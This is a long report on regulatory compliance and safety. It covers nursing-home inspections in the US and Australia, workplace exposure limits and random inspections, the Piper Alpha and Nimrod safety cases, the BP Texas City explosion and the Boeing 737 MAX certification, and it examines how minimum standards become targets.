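In Chicago, an inspection team found dietary problems so serious that it could not examine them properly before its federal deadline. It rated every dietary standard as met, sent in the report and arranged for a dietician to visit. Two weeks later the dietician rated many of the same standards as not met.

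Some homes went beyond ritualism and falsified records. Braithwaite and colleagues cite a study in which staff recorded turning 95 per cent of residents at risk of pressure sores every two hours, but observers found that 78 per cent were not being moved even every three hours. In another study, researchers put invisible fluorescent marks on the knots of physical restraints and found that most records of staff untying them on schedule were false. These homes were breaking the rules rather than doing the minimum, so the cases are also evidence of weak enforcement.

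### A thousand rules or 31 standards

By 1986 the United States had more than 500 federal standards for nursing homes, and most states had at least as many of their own, so an inspector had around a thousand to check. In 1990 the average annual inspection took 156 inspector-hours on site, which would have allowed about nine minutes for each rule if inspectors had done nothing else. One inspector said colleagues used about a tenth of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others.

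At the end of an inspection, a good American team pooled the problems it had noticed and searched the rulebook for rules to cite. The team leader then marked all the other rules as met, usually without reading them. "Met" could therefore mean that the home complied or that nobody had checked. The number of violations also depended on how long the team searched. Restraining a resident without good reason might breach separate rules on restraint, doctors' orders, personal choice and freedom of movement, so one team might cite a single violation where another cited four.

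Between 1987 and 1997, Australian inspectors used 31 broad standards, such as one requiring a homelike environment, and had no set procedure for rating them. Because there were so few standards, the team could discuss each one and list the evidence for and against compliance. The inspectors then had to explain every rating to the home's managers, whereas American teams explained only the failures. If the Australian inspectors had no evidence on a standard, they therefore had to go and get some.

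In Australia, agreement on homes' total scores was between 0.93 and 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on individual standards was also high, including between 0.77 and 0.89 for the homelike environment. Total scores alone can hide disagreements, because two people who each fail a home on one standard, but not the same one, will both give it 30 out of 31. Braithwaite and colleagues describe agreement among American inspectors as extremely low.

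Such agreement is surprising for a standard as subjective as "homelike". The inspectors reached it by asking residents questions instead of debating the word, such as whether they felt free to put up their own mementos and had somewhere inviting to chat with friends. Inspectors can similarly agree on whether residents like their food, even if they never agree on what good food is.

### How more rules gave inspectors more discretion

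Legislators write detailed rules partly to limit inspectors' discretion, but a thousand overlapping rules increased it, because an inspector who found a problem could choose which rule to cite. A Chicago inspector explained in 1989 that the same problem could be cited under a rule that made it a repeat violation, under one that carried no real consequences, or under both. Inspectors chose partly by how serious the home's problems were overall and how hard its staff had been trying, which may be sensible but relies on personal judgement.

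The thousand rules grew out of demands from several groups, none of which set out to create so many. When inspectors cited one home but not a similar one, the cited home complained that the standard was vague, and its trade association asked for more precise wording. Consumer groups also wanted more precise wording because they thought vague standards were unenforceable. Lawyers were trained to distrust vague language, and researchers wanted every inspector to follow the same procedure.

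Politicians could therefore please both sides by telling the industry that a new rule was fairer and consumer groups that it was tougher. The rule cost the state almost nothing, because inspectors usually got no extra time to enforce it and spent less time on the older rules instead. Nursing-home managers often welcomed set procedures too, with the attitude "Give us the rules and we'll play the game."

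### How far the account holds up

Much of this account depends on how the researchers interpreted what they saw. They had not expected ritualism to be the dominant response to regulation, and several American inspectors agreed with their description of how teams coped with the rules. But the researchers sometimes influenced the inspections they observed. After one American inspection, John Braithwaite asked why a medication error rate of 9.7 per cent had not put the home in breach. The inspectors replied that the rate was really 7.8 per cent, then realised that the limit was 5 per cent and rushed upstairs to change the report.

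John and Valerie Braithwaite had advised the Australian government on nursing-home regulation in each of the three decades before *Regulating Aged Care* appeared, so they were not neutral judges of the Australian system. In a favourable review of the book, Aherne (2009) nonetheless credits the team with the credibility of an "honest broker" because its members came from outside health care.

They concede that their finding about consistency "may simply not have been true", because the studies behind it were small and had design flaws. The two countries also differed in more than the number of rules. American homes had 107 residents on average, against about 40 in Australia, and two people may find it easier to agree about a small home. A fairer test would have given similar American homes different numbers of rules.

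Inspectors can also agree with each other and be wrong. Australian inspectors rated 94 per cent of homes as meeting the standard on pain, yet the researchers believed they were seeing residents in needless pain. American inspectors were better at checking for it, paying more attention to asking residents about pain, watching treatments and finding out whether staff knew the signs. On this standard, at least, inspections were worse in Australia, which had fewer rules.

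Australia's next system suggests that a short list of broad standards does not help much if inspectors are reluctant to fail anyone. After 1997 the country moved to accreditation, which still used broad standards and emphasised results for residents, but inspectors found compliance in more than 99 per cent of their ratings. Even two inspectors who assigned ratings at random in that proportion would agree 98 per cent of the time. Braithwaite and colleagues thought the system was too close to the industry.

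Heavy American regulation did have some successes. Braithwaite and colleagues credit it with driving most of the crooks and many of the worst homes out of the industry. Use of physical restraints also fell sharply once inspectors began making clear that it was unacceptable.

### Staffing around inspections

American inspections are unannounced but come roughly once a year, so managers can often guess when the next one is due. Homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around the inspection. In 2016 the federal government began collecting daily payroll records, and Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski analysed a year of them from more than 15,000 homes. Physician's Weekly reported that staffing rose in the week before an inspection, peaked during inspection week and then fell.

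The payroll records also showed lower staffing than the homes' own reports. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski attributes the gap to self-reporting and to unusually high staffing at inspection time. Older studies of staffing minimums that relied on those reports may overstate homes' normal staffing.

Huang and Hirth found a similar pattern in Oklahoma between 2007 and 2012, where staffing was 6.3 per cent higher on average during an inspection. Homes also prepare by admitting fewer patients, temporarily discharging more of them and improving the care they give, according to Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*. Nearly all of these changes disappear as soon as the inspection ends. Even so, Chen and Dillender found that inspection ratings predict which homes are better.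 A good rating is thus useful for comparing homes, but it probably overstates how good a home is on an ordinary day.

Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that nursing homes reduce their efforts after an inspection and increase them as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same cycle. They estimate that unpredictable timing increases effort as much as a 10 per cent rise in the number of inspections would, with little loss of information about quality.

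The payroll studies are strong evidence that homes target what is measured, much as American cities had cleaner air on the days when monitors were running. They are less clearly evidence of ritualism, because a manager who brings in more staff for an inspection still knows what good care requires, and the patients do benefit for a while. The studies also cover only the United States, so they cannot show whether homes would behave differently with fewer rules.

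Inspections can also change specific aspects of care. *Nursing Home Surveyor and Survey Team Characteristics Across States* (Skinner and Stevenson, 2025) cites research in which homes improved on the points inspectors had faulted.

### A duty to keep improving

Braithwaite and colleagues want regulators to push nursing homes to improve even after they meet the minimum standards. They propose two ladders of responses. On the first, inspectors respond to a problem with persuasion, then public disapproval and penalties, and finally closure of the home. On the second, they encourage a home's strengths with praise, prizes and grants. They keep the ladders separate because a home that expects a reward for fixing a problem has a reason to delay the fix until inspectors offer one. No country had tried the full scheme, so it remains a proposal.

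Some evidence supports one part of it, the way inspectors treat staff. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite earlier followed more than 300 Australian homes for two years. Compliance improved by 39 per cent where inspectors firmly disapproved of failures but treated staff with respect. It fell by about as much where they disapproved and made staff feel like bad people, and by less where they were simply tolerant. But inspectors were not assigned to homes at random, so differences between the homes may explain part of the result.

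Australia's accreditation system already required homes to show continuous improvement. For example, a home might survey residents' families about privacy and show that the results were getting better. The researchers thought this requirement was beginning to work, and they saw homes bring in consultants to measure residents' pain with standard tests.

The researchers also saw the new duty become another routine. Homes filled their lists of improvements with ordinary repairs, such as fixing loose handrails. One inspector, short of time, asked for three improvements under a particular standard, and another suggested counting a new gardener as an improvement. A director of nursing kept a second list of improvements at the back of a notebook to save for the next visit. The researchers heard of homes letting something get worse so that they could improve it later. Carmakers had a similar incentive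 when the EU defined their targets as percentage cuts from a starting value.

Braithwaite and colleagues doubted that courts could enforce a duty to improve. If officials withdrew funding from an excellent home because it had stopped improving, its residents might have to move somewhere worse. Although the law required more than the minimum, in practice Australian officials penalised only homes that had fallen below it.

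### Australia since 2019

In 2019 Australia replaced its accreditation standards with eight new Aged Care Quality Standards. Sturmberg and Gainsford (2019), writing in a journal for Australian family doctors, argue that the official guidance on applying them still concentrated on process. They describe a resident with diabetes who has an unusually high blood-sugar reading. Staff give more insulin, as the protocol requires, but nobody checks whether an infection caused it. After a fall, staff have to prove that they followed every step of the home's procedure, and may never find out why the resident fell.

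The article draws on Braithwaite's work and describes typical scenarios without counting how often they happen, so it is not an independent test of the theory. It does suggest that even a short list of standards can lead to a lot of procedure.

In 2021 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, estimated that at least one in three people in aged care had received substandard care. The government has since introduced a numerical minimum for nursing time, and a new Aged Care Act took effect in November 2025. The Act sets out older people's rights and requires providers to show a commitment to continuous improvement. It has been in force for little more than a year, so it is too early to judge whether homes are improving care or mainly producing evidence of improvement.

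## Workplace and process safety: exposure limits, inspections and safety cases

In factories and on oil platforms, as in nursing homes, an employer can follow the rules and still leave people in danger. Most American limits on workplace chemicals date from around 1970, and the agency that enforces them suggests that employers consider stricter ones. Enforcing minimum standards can still reduce harm, as it did in California, where random workplace inspections cut injuries by 9 per cent. Britain moved away from detailed rules and required companies in hazardous industries to write a "safety case" arguing that their operations were safe. But the safety case for one military aircraft listed fire protection that did not exist.

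### Chemical limits from 1968

A permissible exposure limit is the highest concentration of a chemical that American law allows in the air a worker breathes, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued most of these limits shortly after the 1970 law that created it. That law let the agency adopt existing federal standards without the usual rule-making, so OSHA took most of its limits from rules for government contractors. Those limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association.

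OSHA's shortcut for setting exposure limits expired after two years. Since then it has had to show that a chemical poses a significant risk at the current limit and that industry can feasibly meet a lower one. In 1989 it tried to update hundreds of limits in a single rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in full in 1992, in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, because the agency had not shown this for each substance. OSHA has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances since 1970. FACOSH's *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor on the Adoption* (2019), a report by a federal advisory council, notes that the 1971 limits do not reflect decades of advances in technology and toxicology.

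ACGIH considers only health when it sets its limits, and it opposes turning them into legal standards without a separate analysis of cost and feasibility. Copying its current list into law would therefore not be a simple solution.

OSHA calls many of its own exposure limits "outdated and inadequate". Its website lists them beside those of California, ACGIH and the federal government's workplace-health research institute. OSHA believes that exposure above some of these alternative limits may be hazardous even when it is legal, so it does not treat compliance with its own limits as proof of safety.

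*The Problem with PELs*, published by LHSFNA, a health and safety fund for construction labourers, describes a common belief that the legal limit is a "magic number" dividing safe exposures from hazardous ones. Many legal limits are ten times the corresponding ACGIH limit, so a worker could breathe five times what ACGIH recommends and still be at only half the legal limit.

### Which limits employers use

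The best available figures on employers' practice come from a trade magazine's survey of its subscribers, who are safety specialists. ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* reports that 85 per cent of them used OSHA's limits, 35 per cent used ACGIH's and 24 per cent used their own company's. The company limits were almost always stricter than OSHA's.

Many respondents evidently used more than one set. The percentages imply that between 26 and 65 per cent used OSHA's limits but neither ACGIH's nor their own company's. So a substantial group relied on the legal limits, and another substantial group looked beyond them. The survey probably overstates how many employers look further, since a firm with a safety specialist who reads a trade magazine is likely to be more careful than most. OSHA also notes that many large industrial organisations have felt obliged to add internal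 limits.

None of this shows how much of a chemical workers breathe. A factory might test its air and find the chemical at a tenth of the legal limit, much as many sewage works discharge far less than their permits allow. OSHA has more than 2.6 million exposure measurements, but its inspectors do not choose workplaces to represent the whole country. A test for levelling down would also need exposure measurements from before 1971.

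The clearer problem is that exposure limits have not been updated as knowledge of the hazards has improved. Even if every employer obeyed the law, some workers would face exposures that OSHA itself considers potentially hazardous.

### Random inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces where someone has complained or been hurt. Injuries there might well fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. California's regulator avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

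Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. Workers' compensation is the insurance that covers injured employees' treatment and part of their lost wages. The researchers found no discernible harm to firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages, although a study of this size could miss a small effect.

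Costs fell by more than injuries did, which suggests that the improvement was real and that employers had not merely discouraged workers from reporting injuries. Minor injuries are the easiest to leave unreported, so underreporting should have raised the average cost of the remaining claims. Instead, the average cost per injury was roughly a fifth lower (0.74 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.81). That estimate is imprecise, because a few serious injuries can account for much of the total cost.

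This is strong evidence that enforcing minimum standards reduces harm. It does not show whether the standards also hold back the best employers, because both groups faced the same standards and differed only in whether they were inspected.

### Robens and the problem of apathy

An influential British report of 1972 had been much less optimistic about detailed rules. It came from a committee appointed by the government in 1970 to review workplace safety law and led by Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry. The committee blamed accidents largely on apathy among employers and workers. The historian Mike Esbester quotes its complaint that the existing system encouraged "rather too much reliance on state regulation" and too little personal responsibility. This resembles the objection that minimum standards become targets, since people who leave safety to the state have little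 reason to do more than it requires.

The committee had some evidence that the system was working poorly. Recorded accidents and ill health seemed to have stopped falling by the late 1960s, and technology was changing faster than officials could write rules. But weak enforcement, better reporting or a shift towards more dangerous work could also have stopped the figures from falling. To show that detailed rules made people careless, the committee would have needed to compare workplaces under detailed rules with similar ones under looser rules.

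In 1973 the critics Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong made the related argument that it was easy to blame an accident on inattention or poor supervision without looking for deeper causes. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) traces the report's assumptions about accidents and the state to social, economic and political conditions in 1960s Britain.

In the Californian study, inspectors enforced detailed rules and injuries fell, which counts against the strongest form of Robens's argument. A looser system might still have worked better. Robens also had a good argument that did not depend on apathy, which was that regulators tended to write detailed rules after accidents, so the rules often missed the hazards of new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 therefore set general duties and left employers more choice about how to meet them.

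### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the British offshore safety regime before the disaster as a rigid set of regulations that applied equally to every installation, with inspections to enforce them. An operator could comply with every regulation without examining how a fire might spread on its own platform.

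Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in November 1990. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, according to Barrell (1992). The central change was that each operator had to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, an operator might claim that a gas explosion in one part of a platform would not kill people in the living quarters. It could argue that a wall would contain the blast until they escaped, and offer test results for the wall as evidence.

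Baily (1996) explains in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that the regulations came into force in 1993 and that operators had fully implemented them by November 1995. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, had to accept a platform's safety case before the platform could operate. Some prescriptive rules remained. Mansfield (1992) wrote that goal-setting rules would "supplement" the older ones.

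A safety case is a form of management-based regulation, so someone has to judge whether its argument is good enough. Cullen wanted writing one to benefit the operator as well as the regulator, and described it as a way for an operator to demonstrate the safety of its activities "to itself".

*The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson) describes how some people urged the United States to adopt a similar system after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. But the evidence that it works better was thin. Sujan's (2016) review of several industries cites studies that found little evidence of how effective safety cases are as a regulatory tool.

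### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that carried very hot air through the lower part of the aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling. It traced the danger to design flaws introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

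The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* notes that quite possibly no part of the aircraft had malfunctioned. If so, checking that each part worked as designed would not have revealed the danger, but a good safety case should have, because it would have covered the risk of having fuel so close to a hot pipe.

The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a ministry team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The table compares some of the safety case's claims about the area where the fire started with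 the facts.

| Claim in the safety case | Fact |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire | The area had no such system |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews also used it routinely during flight |
| Insulation reduced the danger from the hot pipes | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 it had one a fortnight |

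If the claimed leak rate was for a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to produce 30 leaks, which would take more than 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. Maintenance staff could have spotted this mistake, and aircrew could have corrected the claim about the pipe. But very few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at their Scottish base knew that the safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in England.

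The checks failed too. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. At the handover meetings the company gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, accepted the work and later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

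Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. This resembles the ritualism that researchers saw in nursing homes, but the Nimrod case also involved concealment and rule-breaking. QinetiQ's sign-off violated the relevant regulations and standards, and the ministry's team did not follow its own safety plan.

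People had decided that the aircraft was safe before they wrote the document, so this is not quite a case of treating conformity as proof of safety. But the document made matters worse, because anyone who read that the area had fire protection had less reason to investigate the risk of fire.

### Keeping the safety case but changing it

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces keep safety cases rather than return to detailed rules. The review proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming safety. The people who flew and maintained an aircraft would have a major role in writing its risk case. The military would do the work itself instead of paying outside companies, and the documents would be short and easy to understand. Their purpose would be to confirm that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. This is a more modest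 claim than saying the aircraft is safe, and it makes the remaining risks harder to ignore.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that Cullen had found similar faults on the railways when investigating the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Train companies wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, and often relied on outside consultants. One witness told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. Another called the use of consultants "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable" when people used them properly.

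Haddon-Cave told a conference on the twenty-fifth anniversary of Piper Alpha that the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. One result was the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. Its manual adopts much of the review's advice but keeps the name "safety case", and still defines one as a compelling case that an aircraft "is safe" for a given use. The manual also reports that safety cases had too often been stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claims. Audits had found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use them, so changing how people wrote the documents was apparently harder than changing the instructions.

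### Low injury rates at Texas City

The explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 shows how a good result on one measure of safety can distract people from a different danger. Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument wrongly indicated that the level was falling. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. Fifteen people died in and around temporary trailers nearby, and another 180 were injured.

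The federal Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that a very low rate of personal injuries at BP's Texas City refinery had reassured managers. In July 2004 the refinery reported its lowest rate ever. BP's safety head for refining told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls. Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year and a one-in-30 annual chance of a major explosion. If poor maintenance doubles that chance to one in 15, the refinery will probably still have no explosion next year and still report about 20 injuries, so managers need other measures to detect the growing danger.

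Texas City had such measures, and they were getting worse. Leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Staff completed 95 per cent of required actions on process safety (preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases) in 2002, but only 79 per cent in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety said the completion rate had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses in 2003. This is fairly direct evidence that people put effort into what the company rewarded, although budget cuts may also have contributed to the fall.

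Since 1992 OSHA had required refineries to analyse and manage these hazards themselves. At Texas City, staff often completed the paperwork without doing the work it recorded. They marked the position of the trailers as assessed without doing a significant hazard analysis, ticked off start-up steps that nobody had carried out, and marked an outdated version of the start-up procedure as current. Consultants who surveyed more than 1,000 employees shortly before the explosion warned of a "check the box" mentality. Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe.

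The Texas City explosion is mainly evidence of weak enforcement, because BP had fallen below the legal minimum rather than stopping at it. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations and fined the company $21 million. In the previous 20 years, OSHA had collected only $77,860 in penalties at the refinery, although at least ten people had died in incidents there.

OSHA also relied on injury rates, the same misleading measure. It had made only one planned process-safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, and nationally it concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes one of its main programmes, which targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. A refinery with few injuries but a growing risk of explosion could easily escape attention. OSHA had recognised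 this problem in 1990, after an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant, and had proposed a different way to choose inspection sites.

The refining industry still cited injury rates to defend its safety record after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. When a trade union criticised that record, an industry representative replied that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing as a whole. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* reports that Bill Hoyle, a former investigations manager at the Chemical Safety Board, responded that Texas City had also had a low injury rate. The board later found that BP and the drilling company Transocean had also focused on worker injury rates before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion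 Ignored*.

Twenty years after the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board reported significant improvements at chemical facilities, including safer placement of trailers and a new standard on worker fatigue (Safety+Health, *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*).

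## The Boeing 737 MAX: certified as compliant, then two crashes

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as meeting its safety rules. By March 2019 two of the planes had crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software to push the nose down repeatedly. The rules allowed or did not address some of the design's most dangerous features, which supports the objection that regulators mistake conformity for safety. But Boeing also withheld information from the FAA, and the plane may not have met all the rules.

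### How regulators approve an airliner

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the design meets detailed rules on matters such as stalls, controls and cockpit warnings. The fullest technical account of how this process worked for the MAX is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

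The FAA regularly tightens its design rules, and a new aircraft must meet the latest versions. A modified version of an approved aircraft can instead get an amended certificate under the changed-product rule. The parts that change, and any parts the change affects, must generally meet the rules in force when the company applies. But the company can use an older rule if the change is not significant, or if meeting the new one would be impractical or add little to safety. The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft certified in 1967, so it had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 onwards.

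One exception let Boeing omit a system that displays faults to pilots and helps them decide which to deal with first. Newly certified airliners have commonly had one since 1982. Boeing argued that fitting it to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. The system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

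The FAA also delegates much of the certification work to the manufacturer's employees, who are supposed to act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its certification unit, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Most aviation regulators delegate this way, and the review team did not think the amount of delegation was unsafe in itself. But it found that the FAA knew too little about the new software to judge Boeing's work independently. The FAA had planned to review the main safety documents on that software itself, but then delegated the review to Boeing.

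Employees who certify their own company's product have a conflict of interest, as do outside certifiers paid by manufacturers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who represented the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure".

### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, and this changed how it flew. In tight turns at high speed, it might have failed the FAA's handling rules. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) mainly to meet those rules. The software automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that tilts the nose up or down. This changed the force pilots felt on the control column.

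Flight tests then showed that the plane also handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. In March 2016, again to meet a certification requirement, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds and gave it more power to move the stabiliser at those speeds.

The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one and did not check it against the other. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots brought it back up.

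This happened on a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash, soon after a mechanic had replaced the left sensor. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record what they had done, and the next day's crew did not know about it. On that crew's flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes.

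### Which requirements the design met or escaped

| Design decision | Requirement or guidance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Add MCAS for high-speed turns | The plane must handle acceptably | Met in normal operation |
| Extend MCAS to low speeds | The plane must behave acceptably near a stall | The FAA accepted Boeing's tests, but the review team questioned the method |
| Keep the old sensor | Reassess changed parts and any parts they affect | Escaped, because MCAS did not affect the sensor |
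| Rely on one sensor | A hazardous failure must be extremely unlikely | Boeing reached the required figure with a non-standard calculation |
| Rely on pilots to correct a failure | Test guidance allows about four seconds for a response | Boeing followed the guidance |
| Run MCAS without pilot involvement | Trained crews must be able to use cockpit systems safely | Boeing never assessed MCAS under this rule |

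The changed-product rule covered existing parts that MCAS might affect, but not existing parts that might affect MCAS, such as the sensor. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737, but its failure had become more dangerous because a false reading could now cause MCAS to push the nose down. The review team recommended that the rule cover both kinds of parts.

Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. Its calculation included the chance that the plane would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres when the failure happened, which it put at one in a thousand:

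(chance that MCAS fails) × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000.

A failure probability of one in 10,000 is low enough only with the one-in-a-thousand factor, without which the system would have to be a thousand times more reliable. The review team said the factor came from guidance for choosing flight tests and that using it was not a standard way to show compliance.

Boeing also failed to update its safety analysis after extending MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speeds more critical. The review team could find no analysis for any version after Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified Revision E. As with the Nimrod safety case, the hazard reports seemed to describe an already settled design instead of helping people improve it.

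### Four seconds to react

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before responding to a failure, to allow for the time an ordinary pilot might need. They often allow one second to notice the problem and three more to react. Manufacturers seem to have treated this as a prediction of how airline pilots would behave. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

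4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing assumed pilots could easily overcome.

But test pilots know which failure is coming. The review team found no studies to support the guidance, and the three-second figure dated to at least 1968. NASA researchers had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers had to justify the time they allowed for noticing a failure only if they allowed less than one second, so the rules gave them no reason to check whether one second was enough.

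Boeing had evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". At the same rate, the stabiliser would have moved more than twice as far as in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the rules did not require it to.

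Boeing also decided that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would fully correct the stabiliser each time. This followed FAA guidance too, but the crews in the two crashes did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

### Simulator training as a design goal

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would make the plane cheaper for airlines to adopt. The chief project engineer told the House committee that this was a "design objective". In a contract signed in 2011, Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

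This goal affected both the design and what Boeing told the FAA. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding an independent, computer-based check on airspeed, which Boeing already used on its 787. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because the change might have led to a simulator requirement. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed.

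FAA officials later asked whether the many differences between the two planes might together require more training. Boeing replied that FAA guidance did not require anyone to consider their combined effect, and that no earlier Boeing project of this kind had done so. The review team found that the FAA accepted this answer in January 2016. This is a clear example of minimum compliance, because Boeing answered a safety concern by saying that the guidance did not cover it.

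On 30 March 2016, within hours of its managers approving the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign, and most MAX pilots were left unaware that MCAS existed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Conoco also designed its gas wells around a regulatory threshold, but had to cut emissions to stay below it. Boeing could stay below the training threshold partly by leaving out equipment and describing a new system as an old one.

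### Was the plane really compliant?

The review team warned the FAA in its covering letter that compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety". As aircraft systems become more complex, they may interact in ways that the people who write the rules cannot foresee. The House committee went further and argued that two crashes of a compliant plane in less than five months were clear evidence of a "fundamentally flawed" regulatory system.

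The review team's argument is stronger because it explains how a compliant plane can be dangerous. The crashes alone don't show this, since they could also result from a manufacturer breaking sound rules, and there is evidence that Boeing broke some. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with regulations. The review team agreed that they had followed the rules in deciding that the MAX needed only an amended certificate and in choosing which versions of the design rules it had to meet. This does not establish that the plane met all of those design rules.

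Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across so many documents that the team found it hard to tell whether the company had fully demonstrated compliance. According to the certificate, the rule on cockpit systems applied to the whole aircraft, but Boeing had applied it only in part. The team could not determine how the autopilot met another rule, and it questioned the stall tests and the contents of the flight manual. It asked the FAA to re-examine these points, so they are doubts rather than proven violations.

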